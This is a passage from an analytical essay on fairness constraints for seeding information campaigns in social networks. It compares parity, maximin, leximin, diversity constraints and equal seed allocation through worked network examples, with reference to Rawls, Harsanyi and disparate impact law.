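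Another reply to the objection that nobody gains is that levelling down sometimes helps the other group. Suppose the information in the same network is about ten job vacancies, everyone who hears applies, and each applicant has the same chance. If both central people are seeds, group B makes up about a third of the applicants and can expect 3.4 of the jobs. Under parity it can expect five, because it competes with fewer applicants from group A. HIV advice is different, because a member of B loses nothing when a member of A learns how to avoid infection. News falls in between. Saxena and colleagues warn that its unequal spread can leave one part of the population open to manipulation or strengthen echo chambers.

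Some egalitarian philosophers accept that levelling down is better in one respect but deny that it is better overall, because equality is only one value among several. For a planner, that view supports a penalty on the gap in reach more than a strict parity rule. Parfit also noted that the levelling-down objection does not apply to people who see equal treatment as a duty and make no claim about which outcomes are better. On their view, a public agency might owe each group the same service. But that argument is weak in the network with two groups of 102, where the agency would withhold advice from A without giving B any more.

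### Disparate impact

Several research teams appeal to American law to support their constraint, but they disagree about which constraint it supports. Rahmattalabi and colleagues present parity as a formal version of disparate impact. Tsang and colleagues say that maximin corresponds to disparate impact, and Farnadi and colleagues also link the two.

Disparate impact doctrine compares the success rates of different groups, as approximate parity does. Maximin depends only on the lowest reach share and can leave another group with twice as much. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 used a rule of thumb that treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. Because that rule uses a ratio, a parity tolerance in percentage points does not match it exactly. Reach shares of 6 and 2 per cent pass a five-point tolerance but fail the four-fifths rule, since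 the lower share is only a third of the higher.

Maximin fits a later stage of a legal case better. A large gap between groups doesn't settle the case, because the defendant can justify the policy and the other side can then point to a less discriminatory alternative. If the planner has already chosen the seeds that do the most for the worst-off group, it is harder to argue that an alternative would have served that group better. The law does not require equal results at either stage, so neither parity nor maximin is equivalent to the legal doctrine.

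Federal enforcement against disparate impact has weakened since 2025. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told agencies to give such enforcement low priority. In December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations it funds. Those rules rest on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so enforcement there depends on the agencies. But Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. An employer who recruits through a social network can therefore still face a private lawsuit over who hears about the jobs.

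## Maximin: raising the group that is reached least

A planner can help the group with the lowest reach share without making all the shares equal. Under the maximin constraint, the planner compares all possible sets of k seeds by the lowest reach share each one gives any group, and chooses the set for which that lowest share is highest. If several sets tie, Tsang and colleagues take the one with the largest total reach. In symbols, the planner looks for the set S that maximizes

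min_C σ_C(S)/|C|,

where the minimum runs over all groups C, and uses σ(S) to break ties.

In the six-person network with p = 1/2 and one seed, the maximin choice is Dee, who also came closest to parity. With two seeds, a planner who looks only at total reach has no reason to prefer Ana and Eve to Ana and Fay. A planner using maximin picks Ana and Eve, because the least-reached group's share is 68.8 per cent with them and 65.6 per cent with Ana and Fay.

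The tie-break matters in the network with two groups of 102 people, where exact parity forced the planner to give up group A's central person. If one of the two seeds is B's central person, B's reach share is 26 per cent. A's share is at least as high whichever person in A is the other seed, so all these choices tie on the lowest share. The planner then picks A's central person because that gives the highest total reach, with 25 more people reached in A.

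The group reached least can also be the majority. Becker, D'Angelo and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in Influence Maximization through Randomization*, simulated a network with a core of 50 people and a periphery of 150. Any two core members had a 50 per cent chance of a tie, and every other pair had 10 per cent. With five seeds chosen for total reach, core members had on average a more than 25 per cent chance of being reached, and periphery members about 5 per cent. Maximin would move seeds towards the periphery, which makes up three quarters of the population.

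### Origins and the version for individuals

Maximin entered this field in 2019, when Tsang and colleagues defined it for groups and Fish and colleagues defined it for individuals. Later papers sometimes give a different source. Saxena and colleagues, for example, credit the group version to Farnadi and colleagues, who published it a year after Tsang and colleagues. *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (Rui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites both 2019 papers and describes the constraint as widely adopted.

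Fish and colleagues derive the individual version from a family of averages. For probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the average is ((p₁^φ + … + pₙ^φ)/n)^(1/φ). At φ = 1, this is the ordinary average, total reach divided by the number of people. Smaller values of φ give more weight to people with low probabilities. For two people with probabilities 1 and 0.1, the average is 0.55 at φ = 1 and 0.18 at φ = −1, and it approaches the minimum, 0.1, as φ goes to minus infinity.

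Of these averages, only the minimum guarantees balance, meaning that if seeds could help the worse-off side, that side gains something whenever the other side pulls ahead. But the proof measures each side by its least-informed member, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose eight people have no ties, two of the first four already have the information, and the planner has two more seeds. Four people will miss out whatever the planner does, so the lowest individual probability of being informed is always zero, and the rule allows both seeds to go to the first four. Maximin applied to the two halves as groups gives both seeds to the second half, so 50 per cent of each group is informed.

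The same difficulty affects real networks, because the lowest probability stays at zero unless every disconnected part of the network has a seed. Fish and colleagues therefore ran their experiments only on the largest connected part of each network. In an email network of 1,133 people, a person's chance of hearing depended less on their number of ties when seeds were people with low probabilities than when an algorithm chose seeds to maximize total reach. The individual version is also hard to compute, and Windham, Wendt and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast algorithms to improve fair information access in networks* that only heuristics are known for it.

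### Leximin

Ties at zero can also occur between groups. If a network has 16 groups with no links between them and the planner has 15 seeds, at least one group is not reached. The lowest reach share is then zero for every choice of seeds, so the planner falls back on total reach and may leave out ten groups instead of one.

Leximin solves this problem. Rahmattalabi and colleagues define it as comparing the lowest shares first, then the second lowest if the lowest are equal, and so on. With 16 groups and 15 seeds, it leaves out one group and gives each of the others a seed.

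Leximin can also disagree with total reach when no group is at zero. Suppose three groups of 100 people could have reach shares of 10, 20 and 60 per cent or of 10, 30 and 40 per cent. The tie-break of Tsang and colleagues selects the first option, which reaches 90 people in total rather than 80. Leximin selects the second, because its second-lowest share is 30 per cent rather than 20. However, exact ties are rare, apart from structural ties like those at zero. Planners estimate reach shares by simulation, and if the lowest shares are 10.1 and 10 per cent, leximin does not compare the second-lowest shares.

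### What the constraint takes from Rawls

Tsang and colleagues motivated maximin by appealing to disparate impact, but other researchers trace it to John Rawls's difference principle. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, summarises the principle as judging institutions by how well their worst-off member does. Rawls argued that people would choose institutions this way if they had to agree on them without knowing their own place in society. He also had a leximin version for ties. Fish and colleagues say only that their rule somewhat resembles the principle, and that caution is justified.

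Rawls was writing about the main institutions of a society and people's prospects over a whole life. A campaign is a single allocation, and the group that hears least about it may be well off in other ways. *Exploring Algorithmic Fairness in Robust Graph Covering Problems* (Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues, 2020) studies five networks of homeless young people in Los Angeles, where a planner trains some of them to notice warning signs of suicide among their friends, knowing that a few may drop out. When an algorithm chose the trainees without regard to race, coverage in each network was 28 to 44 per cent for the least protected racial group and 78 to 96 per cent for the best protected. The least protected group was Hispanic in two networks, Black in one, white in one and of "other" race in one. A planner using maximin would therefore have favoured white youths in one network, whatever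 their position in society.

The benchmark is different too. Rawls's later defence measures everyone's gains from an equal division of income and wealth, as Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. In the six-person network with one or two seeds, the only equal division of reach is for nobody to hear. Any seed makes both groups better off than that, so the benchmark rules out no choice of seeds.

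The argument from the veil of ignorance doesn't transfer easily either. Harsanyi accepted the thought experiment but argued that people in it should maximize expected benefit rather than follow maximin, because anyone who always guarded against the worst outcome could never cross a street. Someone equally likely to be anyone in the network hears the message with probability σ(S)/|V|, so on Harsanyi's view they would choose the seeds with the largest total reach. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had already insisted that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and that his reasons for the first did not depend on the second. Planners who appeal to Rawls therefore need reasons for maximin as a standard of fairness.

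### When one group takes most of the seeds

In one of Harsanyi's examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months from the drug. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle gives the drug to the second patient, although it would do far more good for the first. Rawls could answer that he never meant the principle for a doctor's decisions about patients. A planner using maximin to hand out 15 training places cannot give that answer, because this decision is also small in scale.

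In a network, the equivalent of the second patient is a group with few ties. Suppose 80 people form eight circles of ten, each with a central person who has ties to the other nine, and another 20 people have no ties at all. The planner has ten seeds, and p = 1/2. A central person reaches 5.5 people on average, including themselves, and an isolated person reaches one. To maximize total reach, the planner seeds all eight central people and two isolated ones. This reaches 46 people on average, including 55 per cent of the connected group and 10 per cent of the isolated one.

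Under maximin, six of the ten seeds go to the isolated people, who are a fifth of the population. The plan reaches 27.5 per cent of the connected group and 30 per cent of the isolated group, and total reach falls to 28 people. Compared with the first plan, it reaches four more isolated people and 22 fewer connected people.

Tsang and colleagues raised this problem and saw signs of it in the homeless-youth networks. Their maximin algorithm did surprisingly badly on the diversity constraint, probably because it kept placing seeds in poorly connected groups where each extra seed added little. But the greedy algorithm also did badly when they grouped the young people by sexual orientation. The smallest share reached in any group was near zero, because the algorithm gave one minority a seed in only one run.

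Whether four isolated people should count for more than 22 connected ones depends on what the information is worth to them. Isolated people may need HIV advice more because no friend will pass it on. Maximin does not account for this need, and would lead to the same ten seeds even if the isolated people had no use for the advice.

### Indifference to the gap

People who care about equality also criticize maximin. Becker and colleagues objected that a planner using maximin must prefer reach shares of 0.5 for group C and 1 for group D to 0.499 for both, and the size of D's lead would not change that preference. *Fairness in Social Influence Maximization via Optimal Transport* (2024) therefore wrongly describes maximin as a way of minimizing the gap between groups. Moving seeds to the lowest group often narrows the gap, but this is a side effect. In the network of Ida, Jon, Kim and Lea, the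 seed that most helped the worst-off group also widened the gap.

Becker and colleagues also construct a network with the same conflict. One person can pass information to each of N others, who cannot pass it on, and each person counts as a group. With 100 others, a probability of 1.1 per cent on each tie and one seed, maximin selects the central person, who is certain to hear, while everyone else has a 1.1 per cent chance. A lottery over seeds can give all 101 people the same chance, but that chance is only about 1 per cent, so equality makes everybody worse off, including the 100 people who were behind.

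Defenders of maximin can therefore reply that nobody gains from the more equal outcome. They judge fairness by how well each group does, with priority to the worst-off, so C has a complaint only if some other choice of seeds would help it. Critics judge fairness by comparing groups. They hold that C has a claim to the same service as D, and that getting half as much violates this claim even when no alternative would give C more. As with levelling down, the comparative view is more convincing for job vacancies than for health advice, where maximin seems the better choice.

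The reply doesn't justify giving the lowest group absolute priority. "Nobody gains" is an argument against making every group worse off, and a planner who maximizes total reach can use it just as well. Suppose one option reaches 0.4 of C and 0.45 of D, and another reaches 0.399 of C and all of D. Maximin selects the first, although D loses 55 percentage points so that C can gain a tenth of a point.

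### Setting a minimum in advance

A milder rule requires every group's reach share to be at least a fixed minimum W. The planner then chooses seeds to maximize total reach while meeting that minimum. Maximin is the special case in which W is as high as the budget allows. Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues used this connection in the suicide-prevention study, where at least a fraction W of each group had to have a trained friend no matter which trainees dropped out. To find the highest possible W, the planner tries a value, raises it if some set of seeds satisfies it and lowers it otherwise.

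The network with eight circles and 20 isolated people shows what the planner can choose between.

| Minimum W | Seeds for isolated people | Reach share, isolated | Reach share, connected | Total reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 10% | 55% | 46 |
| 15% | 3 | 15% | 48.1% | 41.5 |
| 20% | 4 | 20% | 41.3% | 37 |
| 25% | 5 | 25% | 34.4% | 32.5 |
| 27.5% (maximin) | 6 | 30% | 27.5% | 28 |

Each step moves one seed and reduces the total number of people reached by 4.5. The last step raises the minimum by only 2.5 points, because the connected group becomes the one reached least. A planner with a fixed minimum can stop at 20 per cent and still double the isolated group's share, whereas maximin requires the planner to continue to the last row of the table.

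The difficulty is choosing W. Maximin always has a solution, since some set of seeds must have the highest minimum. In this network, no set of seeds meets a fixed minimum of 30 per cent, and a minimum of 10 per cent changes nothing because the seeds with the largest total reach already meet it. A public body might be able to justify a figure on grounds outside the network, for instance if a prevention programme is known to work only when a certain fraction of a group has heard the advice. But the same figure can require very different numbers of seeds in different groups. In a group of 20 with one central person tied to all the others, seeding that person gives a reach share of 52 per cent, while a group of 20 people without ties needs four seeds to get to 20 per cent.

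## Diversity constraints: what each group could achieve alone

Tsang and colleagues calculate a separate minimum for each group from its size and the ties among its members, and call these minimums diversity constraints. The name is misleading because the constraints do not require a mixed set of seeds. A planner can sometimes satisfy them by choosing every seed from one group, or violate them despite choosing seeds from every group.

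### Calculating the minimums

For each group C, the planner goes through four steps:

1. Work out the group's proportional number of seeds, k|C|/|V|, and round it to a whole number k_C.
2. Remove everyone outside the group, along with every tie that leads out of it.
3. Find the largest expected number of members that k_C seeds can reach in the network that remains. This is the group's minimum, M_C.
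4. Return to the full network and require σ_C(S) ≥ M_C, where S is the set of all k seeds.

If several seed sets meet every group's minimum, the planner picks the one with the largest total reach.

In the six-person network with p = 1/2, three seeds split exactly in proportion to group size, with two for Ana's group of four and one for Eve's group of two. Without Eve and Fay, Ana still has ties to Ben, Cal and Dee, who have no ties to each other. Seeding Ana and Ben would reach three people on average. Seeding Ben and Cal would reach slightly more, 3.125, because Ana hears from at least one of them with probability 3/4 and Dee hears through Ana with probability 3/8. Eve and Fay on their own can reach 1.5 with one seed, so the minimums are 3.125 and 1.5.

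In the full network, seeding Ben, Cal and Eve reaches 3.5 people in Ana's group and 1.5 in Eve's. That meets both minimums, and no other set of three seeds reaches more people in total, so the constraints don't reduce total reach here. Seeding Ana, Dee and Eve would satisfy equality, since two seeds are in the larger group and one is in the smaller, but it reaches only three people in Ana's group, which is below that group's minimum.

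Step 3 is itself an influence maximization problem, and the planner has to solve it once for every group. If the planner uses the greedy algorithm, a minimum may be too low, in the worst case about 63 per cent of its true value.

### The core

Diversity constraints come from cooperative game theory, which studies how people divide what they earn together. Suppose two people own three gloves each, and a pair sells for €5. Alone, each can sell one pair, but together they can sell three pairs for €15. Any split that gives both of them at least €5 is individually rational, because neither would do better alone. An even split and a split of €5 and €10 both qualify. With more people, several can also leave and sell their gloves together. A split is in the core if no person or group could do better by leaving.

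Tsang and colleagues apply this idea to groups in a network and call it group rationality. No group should be able to do better by taking its proportional number of seeds and using them only on its own members. Rahmattalabi and colleagues say the core inspired it.

Fain, Goel and Munagala had already applied the core to public spending in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (2016), which studies residents' votes on how to spend part of a city's budget. A budget is in the core if no set of residents could use their proportional share of the money to fund something they would all prefer. Suppose nine residents want a park, one wants a library, and the city can divide the money in any way. Maximin gives half to each project, because that does the most for the least satisfied resident. In the core, 90 per cent goes to the park. Diversity constraints similarly limit how many seeds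 a planner can give a small group. In the network with eight circles of ten and 20 isolated people, maximin gives the isolated people six of the ten seeds, while diversity constraints give them two.

Diversity constraints, which Tsang and colleagues based partly on the core, protect only the groups on the planner's list, whereas the core protects every possible set of people. Suppose a planner has ten seeds for a network of 100 people, and one group has 20 members with no ties to each other. The group's proportional share of two seeds would reach two people, so its minimum is two. If ten of the members have friends in another group and each hears from them with probability 0.3, three members hear on average. This meets the minimum even if the planner does nothing for the other ten, who have no ties at all. If those ten were listed as a separate group, they would be entitled to one seed, and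 drawing lots for it would give each of them a 10 per cent chance of hearing.

*The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), a survey, covers a middle position in which only cohesive groups, whose members want much the same projects, can object. Groups based on gender or race may not be cohesive in this sense, and the members who would hear the information if the group left may not be the ones who miss out now. The members also cannot share out their chances of hearing it so that everyone gains, as they could with money they had earned together.

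Groups in a network also cannot actually leave, unlike players in a cooperative game, where a division outside the core may not last because players can leave. Young people at a drop-in centre cannot take their training places elsewhere, and even if they could, they would still have friends in other groups. Diversity constraints therefore need a justification based on fairness.

### Is a group entitled to what it could achieve alone?

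The argument for the constraints is that each group is entitled to a proportional number of seeds and to the reach it could get from those seeds by itself. A plan that reaches fewer of its members therefore deprives the group of something it is owed.

Equality rests on the same first premise. The premise is most convincing when the groups supply the seeds, as when several community organisations pool their money to train peer leaders. If one agency pays for all the training places, a group's need for the information could be as good a basis for its share of them as its size.

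The second premise gives well-connected groups a larger claim. Tsang and colleagues accept that a small, well-connected group may have a better claim than a large, sparse one. In the network with eight circles, the connected group's minimum is 44 of its 80 people, and the isolated group's is two of its 20. If the isolated people had formed two circles of ten, their minimum would be 11, so having no friends in the group lowers it by nine. If they have no friends because others shun them, the constraint builds that exclusion into the standard.

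A planner may exceed the minimum, but one who maximizes total reach has little reason to do so for a sparse group. In this network, meeting the two minimums takes all ten seeds.

Diversity constraints can take seeds away from isolated people. Rahmattalabi and colleagues describe a network of 12 people in which one group has a central person with ties to eight others, and the other group has three people with no ties. With four seeds and p = 0.8, total reach is largest when the central person and all three isolated people are seeded. This reaches 82 per cent of the larger group and 100 per cent of the smaller one, or 10.4 people in total. But the larger group's proportional number is three seeds, and it can meet its minimum only if it gets all three, which leaves one for the isolated people. Reach then rises to 88 per cent in the larger group but falls to 33 per cent in the smaller one, and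 total reach falls to 9.0.

In this example the constraint widens the gap between the groups from 18 to 55 points, but the result depends on p. With p = 1/2, the isolated people start much further ahead, and the constraint narrows the gap from 44 to 34 points. The larger group also has a legitimate complaint about the first plan, which gives it one seed in four although it has three quarters of the people.

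Fang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Scalable Fair Influence Blocking Maximization via Approximately Monotonic Submodular Optimization*, that diversity constraints break down in sparse or unbalanced groups, but their example gives this claim little support. In a well-known network of friendships in a karate club, a planner immunises three people against a rumour. The least connected of the three groups has 12 per cent of the exposure to the rumour but gets 19 per cent of the protection under diversity constraints, more than its proportional share.

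The results on the homeless-youth networks are also reassuring, since seeds chosen under diversity constraints came close to maximin's results for the least-reached group. The low minimums matter most when a group is both sparsely connected and cut off from the rest, as in the network with eight circles.

### Ties to other groups

Step 2 removes all ties between groups, which can make a well-served group look isolated. In an example network from Tsang and colleagues, one person, the hub, is tied to many people who have no other ties, and two others, call them Gus and Hal, are tied only to each other. The hub's friends and Gus form group C, while the hub and Hal form group D. Suppose the hub has 20 friends, p = 0.1 and there is one seed.

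Nobody in either group has a tie to another member of the same group, so if each group's proportional number of seeds is rounded up to one, each minimum is one person. Seeding the hub reaches two people in C and one in D. This meets both minimums, even though C has 21 of the 23 people and gets no seed.

C's minimum is one person, but the most it could get from a single seed in the full network is two, when the seed is the hub. A planner could use this higher figure as the standard instead. Tsang and colleagues define it but leave it out of the constraint. When the groups do not overlap and each group's proportional share of seeds is a whole number, a planner can always meet the higher standard too. Each group gets the seeds that are best for it, wherever they are in the network, and the other groups' seeds can only add to its reach.

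Removing the ties between groups can be justified if a group would really run a separate campaign in a separate place. In most networks, though, the ties exist whether or not the groups share a campaign, and there is no obvious reason to leave them out of a group's claim. Removing them also leaves open who should benefit from them. In the glove example, any split that gave each person between €5 and €10 was acceptable. In a network, the split is whichever one gives the largest total reach, so the extra reach goes to the group that is easiest to reach.

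The result can also depend heavily on how the planner defines the groups. Suppose the network's ties stay the same, but Gus now belongs to D as well as C, which can happen when one group is based on race and the other on gender. D now contains the tie between Gus and Hal, so its minimum rises from 1 to 1.1. Seeding the hub reaches only one person in D, which is 0.1 below the minimum. Gus is the only seed that meets both minimums, and choosing him reduces total reach from 3 to 1.1.

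### A guarantee against being worse off

Rahmattalabi and colleagues object that diversity constraints do not aim to reduce inequality. A defender can agree, because the constraints are meant to ensure that no group does worse in a joint campaign than it would have done alone with its share of the seeds. Every group can reach this minimum and the results can still be unequal.

This protection is valuable when groups can choose whether to take part. A community organisation that puts money into a shared programme will want to know that its members are not subsidising everyone else. Diversity constraints are much less useful to a city that wants to close a gap in knowledge about HIV, because a group with few ties can stay far behind even when the planner meets every group's minimum. The city needs to reach a fixed minimum share of each group or limit the gap between groups, perhaps in addition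 to using diversity constraints.

### Rounding up or down

Tsang and colleagues round each group's proportional number of seeds up, to remove any doubt that the group gets a fair share. Farnadi and colleagues also round up, while Rahmattalabi and colleagues round down. The choice of rounding can determine whether any plan satisfies the constraints.

Rounding up each group's share of seeds can allot more seeds than the planner has. If the groups do not overlap, the excess can be as large as the number of groups minus one, so a planner with 15 seeds and six groups might need 20. When there are no ties between groups and p is below 1, a group can reach its minimum only with its full rounded number of seeds, so no plan works if the rounded total exceeds the seeds available. Ties between groups help only if enough information crosses them. In the network with the hub, one seed met the minimums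 of two groups, although each minimum was calculated as if the group had its own seed.

In the six-person network, no pair of seeds satisfies the diversity constraints, even with the one tie between the groups. The groups' proportional numbers of seeds are 1.33 and 0.67, which round up to 2 and 1, so the minimums are the same as with three seeds, 3.125 and 1.5. Ana and Eve, the best pair for total reach, reach only 2.75 and 1.5. Of the budgets from one to six, only three and six, where the proportional numbers are whole, have a solution.

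Tsang and colleagues give a seed set a value of zero if it violates any constraint. When no set satisfies them all, seeding Ana and Eve has the same value as seeding nobody, so the planner has no guidance on which set to choose. Their algorithm's guarantee also assumes that some set satisfies every constraint. In their experiments, they report the average percentage by which each plan falls short of the minimums. This figure is more useful because it distinguishes a plan that narrowly misses the minimums from one that ignores a group.

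Rounding down always leaves a solution if the groups do not overlap. The rounded numbers add up to no more than the budget, so the planner can give each group the seeds it would choose for itself and put any remaining seeds anywhere. This argument fails if people belong to several groups. Groups based on race already account for the whole budget, as do groups based on gender, so the same seeds have to serve both sets of groups.

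Rounding down can leave small groups with no guarantee. The group of four at the drop-in centre, whose exact share is 0.92 of a place, would have a minimum of zero, so a plan that reaches none of its members would satisfy the constraint. With six groups in a network of this size, such small groups are likely.

A planner could instead round some groups' seed numbers up and others down so that they add up to the budget, as many electoral systems do when they allocate seats. In the six-person network with two seeds, each group would get one seed, and choosing Ana and Eve would satisfy both constraints. A solution always exists under this method if the groups do not overlap, but a group whose proportional number is well below one may be rounded down to zero and have no guarantee.

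Another approach avoids rounding. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) studies projects that a city must fund fully or not at all. In its main version of the core, a group that leaves can use the whole budget, but its benefit is multiplied by its share of the population. In the six-person network with one seed, Ana's group could reach 2.5 of its members alone, so its minimum is two thirds of that, or 1.67. Eve's group could reach 1.5, so its minimum is a third of that, or 0.5. Seeding Dee reaches 2 members of Ana's group and 0.75 of Eve's, which meets both minimums.

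These minimums are lower than those of Tsang and colleagues whenever returns diminish. With three seeds they are 2.58 and 0.67, compared with 3.125 and 1.5. Even so, it may be impossible to meet them all, because one seed cannot serve two groups with no ties between them. Fain and colleagues prove that a solution always exists in some settings, such as electing a committee, if each person may fall short by a small fixed amount. Their proof assumes that benefits are additive, so it does not apply to a cascade.

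## Where the constraints conflict: one network worked through

Farnadi and colleagues warn that a planner cannot satisfy equality, equity, maximin and diversity at the same time. They give no proof, only a parallel with a theorem about risk scores, which shows that several common definitions of fairness often cannot hold together. One small network shows that the four constraints can conflict, and changing it slightly shows what the conflicts depend on.

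The network is a constructed example. Group A has 40 people in five separate stars. Each star has a hub tied to seven people, the spokes, who have no other ties. Group B has ten people with no ties. Information passes along each tie with probability p = 1/2, and the planner has five seeds.

A seeded hub reaches 1 + 7 × 1/2 = 4.5 people on average. A spoke who is the only seed in a star reaches three, because the hub hears with probability 1/2 and each of the other six spokes with probability 1/4. A seed in B reaches nobody else. Each row of the table gives the plan with the largest total reach among those that satisfy its constraint.

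| Constraint | Seeds | Total reach | Reach share, A | Reach share, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Five hubs | 22.5 | 56% | 0% |
| Equality | Four hubs, one member of B | 19 | 45% | 10% |
| Diversity | Four hubs, one member of B | 19 | 45% | 10% |
| Maximin | Two hubs, three members of B | 12 | 22.5% | 30% |
| Parity within 2.5 points | Three spokes in different stars, two members of B | 11 | 22.5% | 20% |

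Equality gives A four of the five seeds because A has four fifths of the people. Diversity requires reaching at least 18 people in A, as many as A could reach alone with four seeds, and at least one in B, as many as B could reach alone with one. Only seeding four hubs and one member of B meets both minimums.

Under maximin, the planner chooses the number of seeds in B that makes the lower of the two groups' reach shares as high as possible. Two seeds in B give reach shares of 34 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B, three give 22.5 and 30 per cent, and four give 11 and 40 per cent. The planner therefore places three seeds in B, which gives a lower share of 22.5 per cent.

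Parity is harder to satisfy, because each seed in B moves that group's share by ten points. With two seeds in B, A's share must lie between 17.5 and 22.5 per cent, which is seven to nine people. Three hubs would reach 13.5 people, so the planner has to replace some hubs with spokes. Exact parity is possible with a hub, one of its spokes, a spoke in another star and two members of B. These seeds reach 20 per cent of each group, but only ten people in total.

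### Parity against maximin

The maximin plan reaches 30 per cent of B, compared with 20 per cent under parity, and the same number of people in A. It violates parity because the gap between the groups is 7.5 points. Two hubs reach as many people as three spokes in different stars, so a planner could satisfy parity with two hubs and two members of B and have a seed left over. Giving that seed to a third member of B produces the maximin plan. The levelling-down objection applies again, but here parity reduces coverage of B, the group with no ties.

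A tolerance of 7.5 points would allow the maximin plan, but the planner would still not choose it, because a hub, two spokes in other stars and two members of B reach more people in total, 12.5, with a gap of about six points. B's share stays at 20 per cent.

Fang and colleagues favour parity partly because the rule does not depend on how well each group is connected. But the choice of seeds still depends on those connections. In this network, a planner can satisfy parity only by leaving hubs out, wasting a seed or placing two seeds in the same star.

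The conflict is often smaller when a planner has many seeds and can adjust each group's share gradually. Du and colleagues tested, on two kinds of artificial network and on BlogCatalog and Flickr, a method that maximizes the lower of two groups' mean outcomes. The method also nearly equalized the groups, leaving a gap of at most 0.013 between their means. Giving seeds to the best-connected people in each group at equal rates left gaps of 0.40 to 0.73.

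Amherst41, the Facebook network, was an exception. The maximin method left a gap of 0.137 between men and women. Dividing the seeds differently among the best-connected people of each gender cut the gap to less than 0.001. The maximin method had also searched these divisions, so closing the gap this way cannot have helped the gender with the lower mean and may have made it worse off.

Maximin can leave a wider gap between groups than maximizing total reach without regard to group. In an example by Rahmattalabi and colleagues, there are 11 blue people, 11 black people and 22 white people, and one seed. If every attempt to pass on the information succeeds, the largest total reach comes from seeding a blue person who informs four other blue people and four black people. This reaches 45 per cent of blue people, 36 per cent of black people and no white people. Maximin instead selects a white person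 who informs six blue people and one black person. The white share rises to 4.5 per cent, but the blue share rises to 55 and the black share falls to 9. The gap between the most and least reached groups grows from 45 to 50 percentage points. This can happen because a seed in one group can mainly benefit another.

### How far apart maximin and parity can be

Becker and colleagues prove that the best maximin plan can violate parity by a factor that grows with the size of the network. The proof uses their network of one central person who can inform N others, with each person as a group and one seed. Information passes along each tie with probability (1 + ε)/N, where ε is a small positive number, and the planner may choose the seed by lottery.

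Suppose the lottery picks the central person with probability x and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The central person then hears with probability x, and each of the others hears with probability

x(1 + ε)/N + (1 − x)/N = (1 + εx)/N.

This probability rises with x, so maximin requires x = 1. The central person is then certain to hear, while everyone else hears with probability (1 + ε)/N, so the central person's chance is N/(1 + ε) times as high. With ε = 0.1, that is about 91 times as high with 100 others and about 9,100 times as high with 10,000 others.

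Parity requires x = (1 + εx)/N, so everyone has the same chance, x = 1/(N − ε). With 100 others and ε = 0.1, total reach falls from 2.1 people under maximin to about one.

The result also holds when neither group is a single person. Suppose there are ten copies of the network with one central person and 100 others. The ten central people form one group, and the remaining 1,000 people form the other. With ten seeds, maximin selects all the central people, and their reach share is still 91 times that of the other group. This factor grows with the number of people each central person can inform, but adding more copies alone would not change it.

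### Equality against parity and maximin

Equality conflicts with parity here because a seed in A reaches more people than a seed in B. One seed in B always reaches 10 per cent of the group. Four seeds in A reach at least 15 per cent, the share when the planner puts all four in the same star, on the hub and three spokes. The gap is therefore at least five percentage points, and it grows to 35 when the planner seeds four hubs in A.

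Giving each group a proportional number of seeds can also make the gap worse than ignoring groups does. Becker and colleagues tested a method that allocates seeds this way and places each group's seeds where they reach the most members of that group. On a network of messages between students at the University of California, Irvine, this method violated parity more than the greedy algorithm did.

Equality and maximin conflict because the members of B are isolated and can hear only if they are seeds. Maximin therefore gives B three of the five seeds, a seed rate of 30 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in A. Equality requires a rate of 10 per cent in both groups.

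The networks Du and colleagues tested show how much this matters when the groups are nearly the same size. The overall seed rate was 10 per cent, except on Pokec, where it was 1 per cent. The rates below are calculated from the gaps the researchers report.

| Network | Seed rates under maximin, approximately |
|---|---|
| Random two-group networks | 14.7% and 5.3% |
| One dense and one sparse half | 17.5% and 2.5% |
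| Flickr | 14.3% and 5.7% |
| BlogCatalog | 11.5% and 8.5% |
| Pokec | 1.4% and 0.6% |

On BlogCatalog, a planner could follow maximin and stay fairly close to equality. On Pokec, one gender has more than twice the other's chance of being a seed, although the rates differ by less than a percentage point.

### Diversity against the other three

In the first table, equality and diversity lead to the same plan. Equality would also allow a plan with four spokes in different stars and one member of B, but diversity would not, because that plan reaches only 12 people in A and diversity requires at least 18.

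Every plan that satisfies diversity also satisfies equality if p is below 1, the groups do not overlap or have ties to each other, and each group's proportional number of seeds is a whole number. Under these conditions, each group needs at least that many seeds to reach its minimum.

Under the same conditions, diversity fixes each group's reach share at exactly what the group could achieve alone, here 45 and 10 per cent. Diversity is therefore compatible with exact parity only if the groups would do equally well on their own. The maximin and parity plans both reach nine people in A, half the minimum that diversity requires for that group.

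Results from more realistic networks differ on how serious this conflict is. On 20 artificial networks modelled on a Californian region, Farnadi and colleagues found that reach was less even across groups under diversity constraints than under an algorithm that ignored groups. When they grouped people by age or ethnicity, the least-reached group also did worse under diversity constraints. Tsang and colleagues used the same networks and reported results broadly similar to those for homeless young people, where the least-reached group did almost as well under diversity constraints as under maximin. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the teams chose seeds by different methods and Farnadi and colleagues assumed that a person with many friends is less likely to hear from any one of them.

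### Adding ties between the groups

Now suppose that the hub of one star also has ties to three members of B. If this hub is a seed, an average of 1.5 people in B hear, in addition to the 4.5 in A.

| Constraint | Seeds | Total reach | Reach share, A | Reach share, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or diversity | Five hubs | 24 | 56% | 15% |
| Equality | The four other hubs, one member of B with a tie to the connected hub | 21.75 | 51% | 15% |
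| Maximin, or parity within 2.5 points | The connected hub, two other hubs, two members of B without ties | 17 | 34% | 35% |

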